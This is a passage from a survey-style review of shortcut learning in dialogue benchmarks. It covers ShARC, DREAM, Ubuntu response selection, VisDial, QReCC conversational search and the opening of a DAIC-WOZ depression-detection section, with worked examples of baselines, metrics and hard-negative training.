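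Verma and colleagues also submitted three variants of their model, UrcaNet, to the official leaderboard. UrcaNet adds markers to BERT's input that show which words of the rule an earlier question covered, how the user replied, and at which turn. The variant that did best on the hidden test set had only the turn markers. They attribute this to the patterns in the original data. But the full model did better on that test set after training on an early version of the modified data than after training on the original. If it could learn only those patterns, training on data with fewer of them should have lowered its score.

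I think these findings are consistent. BERT-QA used the order of the replies when it reliably indicated the answer, and learned other ways to get most items right when it didn't. A high score on the original data doesn't show whether the model used the order of the replies or something else.

### A flaw in how ShARC scores questions

ShARC also scores the wording of follow-up questions with BLEU, but the official evaluation computes BLEU only for items where both the system and the reference ask a question. This is a flaw because answering "yes" when it should have asked a question lowers a system's accuracy but doesn't affect its BLEU score.

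Suppose ten items call for a question. One system asks a question only on the easiest item, and it matches the reference. Another asks one on all ten and matches nine. If the score were the share of matches among the questions asked, the first system would get 100% and the second 90%, although the second is far more useful.

BiSon's published BLEU score for writing questions was high mostly because it was scored on so few of them. When Verma and colleagues penalized systems for failing to ask, its score fell from 54.06 to 14.25 out of 100.

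The heuristic program benefits from the same rule. In the first version of the paper, the program scored 47.78 BLEU-4 on the original development set, higher than E3 (43.42) and UrcaNet (45.76). Copying the conditions in order helps it match reference questions that workers wrote in that order. A program can score even higher if it asks only at the start of a conversation, when the first condition is the obvious guess.

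Luo, Tian and colleagues (2023) still used this flawed scoring rule in *Explicit Alignment and Many-to-many Entailment Based Reasoning for Conversational Machine Reading*. They warned that the BLEU scores of different systems are not strictly comparable because each is computed on a different set of items.

### ShARC scores since then

Luo and colleagues introduced BiAE, which tops the official leaderboard at 77.9%. It splits the rule into single conditions, matches each one with the relevant part of what the user has said, and estimates whether that part confirms the condition, contradicts it or leaves it open. The competition closed in 2024, and the ShARC test set became public that February, so newer language models may have been trained on it.

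On the development set, the larger version of BiAE reached 80.5%, almost 17 points above the heuristic program, whereas BERT-QA led the program by less than five points. BiAE may well use the patterns too, but it must also do much that the program can't.

Early chat models did far worse than the program. When Luo and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo on the development set, its micro accuracy was 35.6% without examples and 41.1% with two. More recent models score between 64% and 70% on the test set without training on the task. Erwin and colleagues' Llama-based system scored 79.0% on the development set, almost nine points higher than on the test set.

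The gap between BiAE and the newer language models is a poor measure of how well each understands rules, because BiAE trained on thousands of items containing all four patterns, which also appear in the test set. A model given only a prompt has had no such chance to learn that an empty history and scenario usually mean "irrelevant". Erwin and colleagues similarly describe their own system as partly shielded from the patterns because most of it had no training on the task. BiAE could also have learned legitimate conventions from the training set, such as how much to assume when a user leaves something unsaid, and the scores don't separate the effect of these conventions from that of the patterns.

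Gann and Gertz tested a more direct way to decide when to ask, one that doesn't depend on the number of earlier questions. Their system, NeSy-RAG, uses a language model to translate the rule text into a short logic program. If the user can't supply a fact, the system runs the program twice, once with the fact set to true and once with it set to false. If the results differ, the fact matters, so the system outputs "more". Otherwise, it gives the answer both runs produced.

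With gpt-oss:20b as its language model, NeSy-RAG got 61% of the "more" items right, compared with 23% when the same model chose the label directly. It got only 53% of the "yes" items right, fewer than the model did by choosing directly, partly because it often treated a fact as missing when the rule didn't require it. Its overall accuracy was 61.1%, even though it had to ask for the user's details and pick the right rule from three. The same language model scored 42.8% under those conditions without the logic program.

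## Word matching in dialogue comprehension and response selection

Unlike most conversational benchmarks, ShARC has a rule text that its conversations follow. In dialogue question answering and response selection, simple baselines rely mainly on matching words.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2019) built *DREAM* from English exams for Chinese learners aged 12 to 22. The dataset has 10,197 multiple-choice questions about 6,444 dialogues, and each question has three options, one of them right. The dialogues are short and easy to read, but in a sample labeled by hand, about 85% of the questions required information from several sentences, and 34% required commonsense knowledge. Only 16% of the right answers occur word for word in the dialogue.

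In one dialogue, a boy refuses to clean his shoes because they will only get dirty again tomorrow. He then asks for food, and his mother replies that he will only be hungry again tomorrow. The question is why she won't give him anything to eat. The right answer is that she wants to correct his bad habit, though nobody in the dialogue says so. She does mention that he had lunch at school, which is one of the wrong options.

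### The sliding-window and distance scores

Sun and colleagues started from the sliding-window baseline that Richardson and colleagues had introduced with MCTest. For each option, let T be the set of distinct words in the question and that option, and let w₁ to w_N be the words of the dialogue in order. A window of |T| words moves along the dialogue, and every word in the window that also belongs to T adds its weight to the score:

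ic(w) = ln(1 + 1 / count(w))

sw = max over j of Σ ic(w_{j+k}), for k from 1 to |T|, counting only words in T

Here count(w) is the number of times w occurs in the dialogue, so a word that occurs once adds 0.69 and a word that occurs twice adds 0.41.

The distance score measures how far the option's words are from the question's words:

d = δ / (N − 1)

δ is one plus the smallest distance, in word positions, between a question word and an option word in the dialogue. The calculation ignores stop words, such as "the" and "at", and option words that also occur in the question. If the dialogue contains no remaining question word or no remaining option word, d is 1. The baseline picks the option with the highest value of sw − d.

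In an invented eleven-word dialogue, a woman says, "The museum opens at ten," and a man replies, "Good. My train arrives at nine." The table gives the scores for two questions, with the right answers in bold.

| Question | Option | sw | d | sw − d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When does the museum open? | At nine | 1.79 | 1.0 | 0.79 |
| | **At ten** | 2.48 | 0.4 | 2.08 |
| | At noon | 1.79 | 1.0 | 0.79 |
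| How long before the museum opens will the man arrive? | **One hour** | 2.08 | 1.0 | 1.08 |
| | Nine minutes | 2.77 | 0.9 | 1.87 |
| | Ten minutes | 2.77 | 0.3 | 2.47 |

For "At ten", the best window starts at the first word and contains "the", "museum", "at" and "ten", for a score of 0.69 + 0.69 + 0.41 + 0.69 = 2.48. "Museum" is the second word and "ten" is the fifth, so δ = 4 and d = 4/10. The baseline gets this question right.

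The baseline gets the second question wrong. The right answer requires subtracting nine from ten, and neither "one" nor "hour" occurs in the dialogue. "Nine minutes" and "Ten minutes" have the same window score, and the baseline selects "Ten minutes" because "ten" is closer to "opens".

Sun and colleagues also adapted the method to dialogue. If a question mentions exactly one speaker, they compute both scores again using only that speaker's turns and average the results. In the second question, that speaker is the man, who says "nine" but not "ten". The method now chooses "Nine minutes", by 0.78 to 0.74, which is still wrong.

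Their enhanced version adds a third score, c. It represents each word as a list of numbers derived partly from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, and looks for the stretch of dialogue whose average is most similar to the option's. The full formula is:

score = (sw_speaker + sw_all)/2 − (d_speaker + d_all)/2 + (c_speaker + c_all)/2

This can connect "car" with "drive", which exact matching can't do.

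### The boosted trees and the neural models

The feature-engineered forest for DREAM is a set of gradient-boosted trees, grown over 600 rounds. Its features are:

- the words of each answer option
- the window and distance scores, for the whole dialogue and for the speaker in question
- the position of the last dialogue word that also occurs in the option, because speakers often settle a matter near the end
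- how often the option's words occur near the dialogue's words in Reddit posts, relative to how common those words are
- the number of ConceptNet relations, such as "part of", between option words and dialogue words
- the similarity score c from the enhanced window

The table gives accuracy on the 2,041 test questions.

| System | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.4 |
| Stanford Attentive Reader (neural) | 39.8 |
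| Gated-Attention Reader (neural) | 41.3 |
| Count of words shared with the dialogue | 42.0 |
| Sliding window | 42.5 |
| Sliding window with distance | 44.6 |
| Co-Matching (neural) | 45.5 |
| Enhanced window | 50.1 |
| Boosted trees | 52.8 |
| Fine-tuned transformer | 55.5 |
| Fine-tuned transformer with speaker embeddings | 57.4 |
| Humans | 95.5 |

The first two neural readers did worse than a plain count of shared words. Co-Matching, which compares the question and the option jointly with the dialogue, beat the distance-based window by 0.9 points. This difference is about 18 questions and could well be due to chance.

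The trees beat all three neural readers. On the development set, they scored 53.3%, while Co-Matching, the best of the readers, scored 45.6%. Most of that lead came from outside knowledge that the readers lacked. Without the Reddit and ConceptNet features, the trees used only visible properties of the text and scored 47.1%, slightly better than Co-Matching.

Outside knowledge mattered even more for the transformer, OpenAI's first GPT model, which had been pretrained on thousands of books. Its best version scored 57.6% on the development set and also had speaker embeddings, which mark whether the speaker in question said each word. When Sun and colleagues started the same network from random weights, it scored 36.2%, compared with 32.8% for guessing. Counting shared words, which needs no training, gives 41.7%. The 6,116 training questions were evidently too few for the network to learn even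 the word-matching rule from scratch.

### Where the trees beat the transformer

On test dialogues with more than about ten turns, the order of the systems changed. The trees scored 57.4%, the enhanced window 56.8% and the transformer 55.7%. The order changed more because the simple methods did unusually well than because the transformer did badly. Compared with their scores on the whole test set, the trees were 4.6 points higher and the window 6.7 points higher, while the transformer was only 1.7 points lower. Sun and colleagues instead attribute the change to a severe drop in the transformer's accuracy on long dialogues. Such dialogues are also rare, since the average has 4.7 turns, so a gap of 1.7 points is weak evidence.

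The results by type of question are more informative. Sun and colleagues call a question a matching question if one sentence of the dialogue states or paraphrases the answer, and a reasoning question otherwise. On a labeled part of the development set, they found:

| Type of question | Boosted trees (%) | Transformer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | 68.1 | 57.0 |
| Reasoning (all) | 49.4 | 56.8 |
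| Summary of the whole dialogue | 47.1 | 73.6 |
| Commonsense | 41.7 | 53.4 |
| Arithmetic | 24.5 | 30.2 |

The trees did far better when a single sentence contained the answer, as one would expect of a system built largely on word matching. The transformer did about equally well on both types, so it can't have relied on word matching to the same extent. (There were only about 66 matching questions, so the trees' lead on them comes to about seven questions.)

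### A tie on a hard test

Co-Matching and the distance-based window tie on DREAM, but both scores are low. The window is only 11 points above guessing and 51 points below people, so neither word matching nor the neural readers of the time solved DREAM. On ShARC, a simple program could handle much of the test, since an overlap rule chose the right action about 79% of the time.

The exam writers put words from the dialogue into the wrong options so that word matching would not reliably find the answer. In 54.5% of the development questions, at least one wrong option resembles the dialogue more closely than the right one does, as measured by approximate text matching. A program that always picked the closest match would therefore get at most 45.5% of them right.

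Sun and colleagues conclude that the three neural readers mainly exploit surface information. They may be right, but similar totals are weak evidence for this, because two systems can both score 45% by answering different questions correctly. They also report that a misleading option of this kind appears in 73% of the questions that the enhanced window, the trees and the transformer all got wrong. This shows little about the transformer, because a question counted only if all three systems failed, and the other two were built on word matching.

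Later scores show that DREAM could separate better systems from word matching. The survey *Advances in Multi-turn Dialogue Comprehension* (Zhang and Zhao, 2021) lists a BERT-based system at 69.0%, a RoBERTa-based system at 88.9% and an ALBERT-based system at 91.8%. All three use larger or better pretrained models than the 2019 transformer. The best system scores 47 points above the distance-based window and less than four points below human performance.

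Those scores are five years old, and today's leading models would probably do at least as well. The exam questions were also freely available online before Sun and colleagues collected them, so some may be in current models' training data.

Researchers now also use DREAM as a test of listening. *AudioBench* (2024) converted the dialogues into synthetic speech and had a language model grade free-form answers on a 100-point scale. A speech recognizer combined with Llama-3-8B scored 86.1, while four models that process audio directly scored between 55.9 and 66.7. Because the answers are free-form, these scores aren't comparable with the multiple-choice accuracies.

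### Choosing a reply when the wrong ones are random

Word matching suits response selection because of how the test is made. For *The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus*, Lowe, Pow and colleagues (2015) extracted about 930,000 two-person conversations from chat rooms where people help each other with the Ubuntu operating system. Each test item has the start of a conversation, the reply that actually came next and wrong replies drawn at random from other conversations. Nobody has to label anything, so it is easy to build a very large test.

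Wrong candidates chosen at random are usually about a different topic. If a user is asking about a printer and only one candidate mentions printers, that candidate is probably right, whatever it says about them. A system can succeed by picking the reply on the right topic, without checking whether it answers the last message.

Lowe and colleagues' TF-IDF baseline does just this. It turns the context and each candidate into lists of TF-IDF values and ranks the candidates by cosine similarity:

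cos(c, r) = Σ cᵢrᵢ / (√Σcᵢ² × √Σrᵢ²)

The result is 0 if the two texts share no words and 1 if the lists are proportional.

Suppose a user writes "My printer stopped after the update" and a helper asks "Which update?" To keep the arithmetic short, count only "printer" and "driver", with a weight of 3 each, and "stopped" and "update", with a weight of 2. "Update" occurs twice in the context, so it gets 4 there. The right reply, "The one with the new printer driver", shares only "printer" with the context:

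cos = (3 × 3) / (√29 × √18) = 0.39

A random reply about unpacking a file shares none of these words and scores 0, so the baseline picks the right reply.

The table shows how often each system ranked the right reply first or in its top five. The recurrent network and the LSTM, a variant that retains information better over long texts, each turn the context and the candidate reply into lists of numbers and are trained to compare them.

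| Test | TF-IDF (%) | Recurrent network (%) | LSTM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 candidates, first | 65.9 | 76.8 | 87.8 |
| 10 candidates, first | 41.0 | 40.3 | 60.4 |
| 10 candidates, in first five | 70.8 | 81.9 | 92.6 |

TF-IDF matched the recurrent network on the hardest of the three measures and scored about 11 points lower on the other two. Lowe and colleagues attribute the tie to the network's trouble with long contexts. *Evaluating Prerequisite Qualities for Learning End-to-End Dialog Systems* (2015) reports separate Ubuntu results in which a retrieval baseline scored 48.8%, compared with 37.9% for a recurrent network and 55.2% for an LSTM.

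Better neural models soon far outperformed TF-IDF. Kadlec, Schmid and Kleindienst (2015), in *Improved Deep Learning Baselines for Ubuntu Corpus Dialogs*, reached 63.8% with a single LSTM and 68.3% by averaging 28 networks. By 2021 the best result in Zhang and Zhao's survey was 88.4%. Kadlec and colleagues point out that 100% accuracy isn't a realistic target, because a random reply such as "ahh ok" can be acceptable.

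Neural models learn something that TF-IDF lacks, but they don't necessarily learn how a conversation proceeds. In one of Lowe and colleagues' examples, the context is about moving drives, and the correct reply suggests using an enclosure and copying by USB. The context and reply share no technical terms. A network trained on a million examples can learn that "drives" and "USB" belong to the same topic, which would improve its score even if it couldn't track who is answering what.

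Another of their examples is harder to explain this way. The LSTM correctly ranked "does n't seem to, no" above a question about transferring files, even though the right reply names no topic. It may have learned that a short denial tends to follow a question, but we can't tell from single examples how often it relied on that pattern.

### An earlier utterance among the candidates

Whang, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested this directly in *Do Response Selection Models Really Know What's Next?*. They trained models on the ordinary Ubuntu data and then altered the test set. In each item, they replaced one of the nine wrong replies with a copy of a random utterance from the same conversation, leaving the original in its place in the context.

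This candidate is on topic, but it is a poor reply because someone has already said it. In the printer example, repeating "My printer stopped after the update" gives a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the context, compared with 0.39 for the right reply, so TF-IDF would pick the repetition.

The pretrained models usually did the same. Each figure below is the share of items on which the model ranked the right reply first.

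| Model | Original test | With an earlier utterance |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.820 | 0.199 |
| BERT, further trained on Ubuntu text | 0.862 | 0.203 |
| ELECTRA | 0.826 | 0.304 |
| ELECTRA, further trained on Ubuntu text | 0.861 | 0.329 |
| Average | 0.842 | 0.259 |

The other eight wrong replies stayed the same, so the new candidate accounts for the whole drop. On average, the models must have ranked it above the right reply in at least 58% of items.

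Mean reciprocal rank scores an item 1 if the right reply is ranked first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The average on the altered test was 0.596. Since 25.9% of items scored 1, the rest must have averaged (0.596 − 0.259)/0.741 = 0.45, which suggests that the right reply was mostly second on those items. The models could still pick out the right conversation, but they could not tell its next utterance from an earlier one.

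A model that had learned what comes next in a conversation would reject copied utterances without a filter. The test can still be criticized as artificial, because the models saw no copied utterances in training and a developer could filter out exact repetitions with one line of code. Whang and colleagues also found that accuracy on the altered test tended to fall as ordinary training went on, which suggests that the models were learning from the random wrong replies to rely on topic.

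BERT with further training beat plain ELECTRA by 3.6 points on the original test but scored 10.1 points lower than ELECTRA on the altered one. Whang and colleagues suggest that BERT's pretraining partly explains the lower score, because one of its tasks is to judge whether two passages belong together, which a model can often do by comparing their topics.

They then added three training tasks that topic alone doesn't solve well:

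- find the place in a conversation where a missing utterance belongs
- find the utterance that comes from another conversation
- find the utterance that came just before the last one, after a program has shuffled the rest

The second can be solved by matching topics, but the other two depend on order. With all three, the average rose by 2 points on the original test, to 0.862, and by 12 points on the altered one, to 0.377. The models still chose a wrong reply in most cases on the altered test.

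Douban, a Chinese dataset, provides less artificial evidence. Its training set uses randomly chosen replies as wrong answers, but its test candidates come from a search that used the last turn of the conversation as the query, so they should tend to be on topic. People then labeled which candidates were suitable. Whang and colleagues' plain BERT model put a suitable reply first on 44.8% of Douban items, compared with 82.0% on Ubuntu. The datasets also differ in language and subject, so the candidates may explain only part of the gap.

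### Training on harder wrong replies

Lowe and colleagues proposed in 2015 choosing wrong replies that resemble the right one, so that a system couldn't succeed just by counting the words a reply shares with the context. Later researchers put such replies into the training data as well. Much of this work uses DailyDialog++, a 2020 dataset in which crowd workers wrote five wrong replies for each conversation, deliberately reusing some of its content.

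Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation*, sorted the faults in such replies into seven types. Some replies get the time wrong, such as an answer about yesterday to a question about Monday. Others would make sense only from the other speaker. For example, when an interviewer asks what salary a candidate expects, the reply "If you work overtime, I will pay you extra salary" is on topic but should come from the employer.

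Researchers produced wrong replies automatically in two ways. The first blanks out parts of a relevant utterance and has a language model fill the gaps as if the utterance belonged to another conversation. The second has a language model write a reply using keywords from the right conversation and the text of a wrong one. They then trained BERT to label replies as suitable or unsuitable, and tested it on both kinds of wrong reply.

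| Wrong replies added in training | Accuracy on written wrong replies (%) | Accuracy on random wrong replies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.8 | 89.3 |
| Retrieved by word overlap | 84.4 | 87.7 |
| Filled-in blanks | 87.5 | 88.3 |
| Generated from keywords | 87.0 | 89.3 |
| Written by people | 91.2 | 88.0 |

Harder examples removed most of the gap between the two tests with little downside. Simply retrieving replies that share words with the context achieved about half of the largest gain.

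In *PNEG*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) showed GPT-3 some wrong replies written by people and had it write new ones. When BERT had to choose between one right reply and five written wrong ones, training on GPT-3's replies raised its accuracy from 67.4% to 93.7%, close to the 95.4% it reached after training on replies written by people. In a separate comparison, drawing GPT-3's examples from a pool of nine conversations worked almost as well as drawing them from a pool of 9,259.

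Part of these gains may come from a new shortcut, in which a model learns to recognize patterns in how people write deliberately bad replies. The writers of inference hypotheses left similar patterns in their text. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the training and test replies written by people have similar distributions. This is less of a concern for GPT-3's replies, because learning to spot GPT-3's style would not help a model on a test written by people. But GPT-3 produced its replies by imitating people's examples, so they may contain some of the same patterns.

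PersonaChat, a dataset of conversations between people with assigned personas, allows a stricter check. Lee and colleagues trained the model with wrong replies from GPT-3, then tested it with a copied earlier utterance among the candidates, as Whang and colleagues had done. Accuracy rose from 31.6% to 68.4%, even though the training replies were not copied utterances. On random candidates, accuracy fell from 81.5% to 77.4%, and Lee and colleagues list such losses as a limitation of their method. We would expect a loss if the model now gives less weight to topic, which is a reliable cue when the wrong candidates are random.

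Gupta and colleagues also checked their models against human ratings of 1,500 replies, most of them produced by dialogue systems. The correlation was 0.30 for a model trained only on random wrong replies, 0.38 with the keyword method and 0.35 with wrong replies written by people. BLEU's correlation was only 0.05. The gains over training on random replies alone are modest, but they are better evidence of a real improvement than the results on the altered test sets, since nobody made the rated replies to exploit a weakness.

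### What pretrained models can do without topic

Results on MuTual suggest that pretrained models can do more than match topics. MuTual is a response-selection dataset based on English listening exams, with one right reply and three wrong ones for each conversation. In Zhang and Zhao's survey, TF-IDF scores 27.9% on it, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so shared words hardly help. DAM, a neural model without pretraining that reached 76.7% on Ubuntu, scores 24.1%. BERT scores 64.8%, and the best systems score 91.6%.

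MuTual has under 9,000 conversations, while Ubuntu has a million training pairs, so DAM may have failed partly because it had too little data. But BERT had the same small training set and still did far better than word matching. It seems that BERT can learn more than topic when it has to in order to reject the wrong replies, and that Ubuntu's random replies mostly don't require this.

A model that depends on topic also makes the opposite mistake, rejecting good replies that share little with the context. If someone asks "Will you join us for the concert?", "It is supposed to rain this week" is a sensible answer, but all the models Gupta and colleagues trained tended to score such replies low.

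Large language models may have a related problem when they grade replies. In *DRE*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) prompted them to score replies from 0 to 5 on qualities such as coherence, and compared them with small models trained for the task. They report that the large models judge wrong replies well, including to some extent those that share words with the context, but are unreliable when several different replies would be acceptable. The small models are better at recognizing varied good replies but are more easily misled by bad ones that look relevant. Zhao and colleagues got closer to human ratings by combining the two.

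## Models that ignore part of the conversation

Unlike a response-selection model that relies on topic, a partial-input baseline receives only part of the input, just as a hypothesis-only classifier for natural language inference receives only the hypothesis. The missing part may be the earlier turns, the latest question, everything one speaker said, or the picture being discussed. If the baseline still scores well, the benchmark hardly tests whether models use the missing part.

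Suppose a model trained on whole conversations gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a model trained without the earlier turns gets 75. Including the earlier turns therefore adds about five correct answers on this benchmark. To find out whether the first model uses those turns, a researcher can delete or scramble them at test time, as Verma and colleagues did when they shuffled ShARC's histories.

A high score is more suspicious when the model isn't given the latest question than when it isn't given the conversation history. Many follow-up questions make sense on their own, so a model can legitimately do well without the history. But nobody can reliably answer a question they haven't seen, so a high score without the latest question needs another explanation.

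### VisDial without the image or the history

*Visual Dialog* (2016) introduced VisDial, a dataset of conversations about photographs. One crowd worker saw only a caption and asked ten questions to imagine the scene better, and a second worker, who saw the photograph, answered them. Version 0.9 has about 1.2 million questions on 123,000 photographs. For each question, a system receives the photograph, the caption and the earlier questions and answers, and ranks 100 candidate answers. The candidates include the second worker's answer, the answers to 50 similar questions about other photographs, and the 30 most popular answers in the dataset.

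Mean rank is the average position of the worker's answer, so lower is better. A random order would give 50.5. Recall at 1 is the share of questions for which the worker's answer comes first.

Massiceti, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Dialogue without Vision or Dialogue*, ranked the candidates from the question alone. Word overlap is little use here, since "What color is the remote?" and "White" have no words in common. They used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a statistical method from 1936, to learn which kinds of answer go with which kinds of question. It works as follows:

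1. Represent each word as a list of 300 numbers from a pretrained fastText model, and average the lists over the question (q) and over the answer (a).
2. Find two matrices, W_Q and W_A, that make W_Qᵀq and W_Aᵀa correlate as strongly as possible across the training pairs.
3. Give more weight to the coordinates with stronger correlations, and rank the candidates by their cosine similarity to the question.

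In an invented example with two coordinates, the first is high for questions and words about color, and the second is high for questions and words about number. The question about the remote is (0.9, 0.1), "white" is (0.8, 0.1) and "three" is (0.1, 0.9). The question's cosine similarity is 1.00 with "white" and 0.22 with "three", so "white" ranks higher whatever color the remote is.

The two matrices contain 180,000 numbers and took two seconds to compute, whereas one of the neural models in the comparison had 17 million parameters and took more than two days to train. Nearly all of the method's performance comes from the second step. *A Revised Generative Evaluation of Visual Dialogue* (Massiceti, Kulharia and colleagues, 2020) left that step out and compared the averaged word lists directly, which gave a mean rank of 57.18, worse than a random order.

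These are the results on version 0.9:

| System | Input | Mean rank | Recall at 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular answers first | none | 26.50 | 23.55 |
| CCA | question | 16.21 | 16.77 |
| Neural, question only | question | 17.89 | 39.78 |
| HREA-QIH-G (neural) | question, image, history | 16.79 | 42.28 |
| CoAtt-GAN (neural) | question, image, history | 14.43 | 46.10 |
| HCIAE-G-DIS (neural) | question, image, history | 14.23 | 44.35 |

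On mean rank, CCA narrowly beat HREA-QIH-G, a recurrent network that uses the question, image and dialogue history, and was about two places behind the best published generative models. Generative models, which include all the neural models in the table, learn to write an answer and rank each candidate by how likely they would be to write it. Models that train on the candidate lists do far better, with a mean rank as low as 5.46 in *Visual Dialog*. CCA trains only on the correct answers, so the generative models are the fairer comparison.

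In *Response to "Visual Dialogue without Vision or Dialogue"* (2019), three of the dataset's creators, Das, Parikh and Batra, accused the critics of cherry-picking mean rank, because CCA does much worse on every other measure. Its recall at 1 is less than half that of HREA-QIH-G, and lower than that of a program that always puts the most popular answers first. They also noted that the 2016 paper had already reported results for models without the image or the history, and that a neural model given only the question reached 39.78%.

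Mean rank and recall at 1 can easily disagree, as these invented ranks for five questions show:

| System | Rank of the right answer | Mean rank | Recall at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 20, 30, 40 | 18.4 | 40% |
| B | 1, 10, 15, 20, 35 | 16.2 | 20% |

System A ranks the correct answer first more often than system B, but when it misses, it ranks the correct answer much lower. Recall at 1 doesn't measure how far down the correct answer falls, while mean rank depends heavily on it. CCA resembles system B in that it gets fewer first places but its misses are less severe.

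In their rebuttal, Massiceti and colleagues argued that a low recall doesn't prove the answers are bad, because many candidates are equally good. For the question "Does she have long hair?", CCA ranked the worker's answer, "No", 41st and ranked "No, it is short hair" first. This is a fair point about the metric, since people accept about 13 of the 100 candidates on average. By the same reasoning, though, a good mean rank doesn't prove CCA's answers are good, and Massiceti and colleagues say they don't recommend CCA as a dialogue system.

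Different wording can't explain all of CCA's low recall either. Version 1.0 of the dataset added a metric called NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives credit for every answer that annotators accepted. CCA scored 0.35 on it, while the 2016 neural models scored 0.51 to 0.53. In 2020, Massiceti and colleagues compared the systems' own answers with sets of acceptable ones, and CCA scored below the neural models on most measures.

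So the claim that CCA is close to the state of the art holds only for mean rank. The criticism of the benchmark is better supported, and the best evidence for it is in the table that Das and colleagues published in reply. Adding the photograph and the history to the question raised recall at 1 from 39.78% to 42.28% and improved the mean rank by about one place. With about 400,000 test questions, the gain is too large to be chance, but it is so small that a score on version 0.9 is weak evidence of whether a system uses the photograph. Das and colleagues concede that the dataset probably has many biases that models can pick up on.

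People need the photograph to answer almost every question. Kim, Tan and Bansal (2020), in *Modality-Balanced Models for Visual Dialogue*, inspected 1,000 questions and judged that 81% could be answered from the photograph without the history. In a separate sample of 200, only two could be answered from the history without the photograph. A model given only the question still scores well because it can often guess the usual answer to that type of question.

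The history matters less than the dataset's creators expected. They had noted that 38% of the questions contain a pronoun, but the pronoun in a question such as "Is it sunny?" doesn't refer back to anything. In *History for Visual Dialog*, Agarwal, Bui and colleagues (2020) showed 885 questions with the photograph but no history to crowd workers, who said they needed the history for only 11%. A model that used the history to interpret the question scored 0.713 on NDCG over the whole validation set, compared with 0.708 for a similar model without the history. On the 97 questions that needed the history, the scores were 0.629 and 0.587. The history does help, but so few of the benchmark's questions need it that the overall score barely changes.

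### Search without the latest question

In conversational search, a system receives a conversation that ends in a question and has to find a passage that answers it. Kim and Kim (2022), in *Saving Dense Retriever from Shortcut Dependency in Conversational Search*, studied this task mainly on QReCC, a dataset with 54 million passages. They measured how often the right passage was among the first ten results.

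The simplest system was BM25, a keyword search formula that, like TF-IDF, gives more weight to rarer words. With the whole conversation as the query, it found the right passage for 65.1% of questions. It found the right passage for 58.4% when the latest question was left out of the query, and for 46.4% when the query was only the previous answer.

In QReCC, a search for the words of the previous answer can find the passage that answers the next question, because consecutive questions often have the same source passage. About 78% of QReCC's questions come from QuAC, an older dataset in which a conversation usually stays on one subject. For example, if someone has just received an answer about an actor's age, a search for the words of that answer will probably find the passage that also answers the next question about the actor.

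Kim and Kim then tested a dense retriever. It uses two BERT networks to turn the conversation and each passage into vectors, and ranks passages by the dot product of their vectors with the conversation's. It found 59.1% of the right passages. A second version, trained and tested without the latest question, found 46.5%, nearly four fifths as many.

They also divided some of the test questions into three groups. First questions have no history, "same topic" questions have a source passage similar to the previous question's, and "new topic" questions do not. The table gives the share of right passages in the first ten results.

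| System | All (%) | First question (%) | New topic (%) | Same topic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 65.1 | 56.1 | 36.3 | 90.8 |
| BM25, no latest question | 58.4 | – | 32.8 | 90.3 |
| Question rewriting, then BM25 | 50.5 | 56.1 | 52.8 | 65.7 |
| Dense retriever | 59.1 | 55.7 | 50.3 | 80.8 |
| Dense retriever, no latest question | 46.5 | – | 30.2 | 75.5 |
| Dense retriever with hard negatives | 76.1 | 70.9 | 63.0 | 88.1 |

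When the topic stayed the same, the latest question made almost no difference to BM25 and changed the dense retriever's score by only about five points. This result is partly true by definition, because Kim and Kim formed the groups by comparing the words of consecutive source passages. The three groups cover only about 1,100 of the 8,209 test questions.

On new topics, the dense retriever with access to the latest question scored 20 points higher than the one without it, so it must have used the question a good deal. Kim and Kim's conclusion that it often disregards the question is therefore a little too strong. A comparison with the rewriting system, which first turns the latest question into one that makes sense on its own, gives better evidence that the dense retriever depends on the history. The dense retriever beat the rewriting system by 15 points when the topic stayed the same, but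 was slightly behind on new topics.

Its training helps to explain this. For each conversation, the retriever learns to score the right passage above wrong ones, and the wrong ones are simply the right passages for other conversations in the same batch. Like the random replies in the Ubuntu data, they are usually about something else. The training loss is:

loss = −ln[e^(s⁺) / (e^(s⁺) + Σ e^(sⱼ⁻))]

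Here s⁺ is the score of the right passage and each sⱼ⁻ is the score of a wrong one. Suppose a retriever scores passages only by topic, giving 5 to any passage on the right topic and 0 to any other. With three off-topic wrong passages, the loss is 0.02, so the retriever has almost nothing left to learn. Adding one wrong passage on the right topic raises the loss to 0.70. To reduce it, the retriever has to use information that distinguishes the two on-topic passages, and the latest question is the obvious source.

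Such a passage is called a hard negative. Kim and Kim collected them in three ways: by a BM25 search with the whole conversation, by a search with a version of the question that people had rewritten to stand alone, and by taking the dense retriever's highest-ranked wrong passages. The third method worked best, and the table shows its results. The retriever trained with these negatives scored higher than the plain dense retriever by 15.2 points on first questions and 12.7 on new topics, but by only 7.3 when the topic stayed the same. The uneven gains suggest that it depends less on the history, although some of the improvement is probably just generally better retrieval. Training a history-only retriever with the same hard negatives would have been a more direct test, but Kim and Kim report no such experiment.

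Kim and Kim illustrate the remedy with a conversation about the James Bond film *A View to a Kill*. After an answer about Roger Moore's age, the user asks how many films he played Bond in. The plain retriever returns a passage about Moore's age records, and the retriever trained with hard negatives returns a biography that gives the number of films. Kim and Kim count the first result as a failure, but that passage also mentions his seven appearances as Bond. It is wrong only because the dataset lists a different passage as the source. If this is common, the scores understate how often the plain retriever finds an answer, and some hard negatives actually answer the question.

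### Depression detection without the participant

DAIC-WOZ is a set of 189 interviews used to develop software that detects signs of depression. A person in another room controls the interviewer, an animated character named Ellie, by choosing from 191 fixed prompts. Each participant's label comes from a depression questionnaire. Many researchers gave their models both sides of the interview, reasoning that the questions help a model interpret the answers.

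In *DAIC-WOZ*, Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) trained each of two models twice, once on the participant's words alone and once on Ellie's. One model was a Longformer, a version of BERT for long texts. The other was a graph network that connects each interview to its words, with the connections weighted by TF-IDF. The graph network gives every word a probability of belonging to the depressed group, so the researchers could see which words it relied on.

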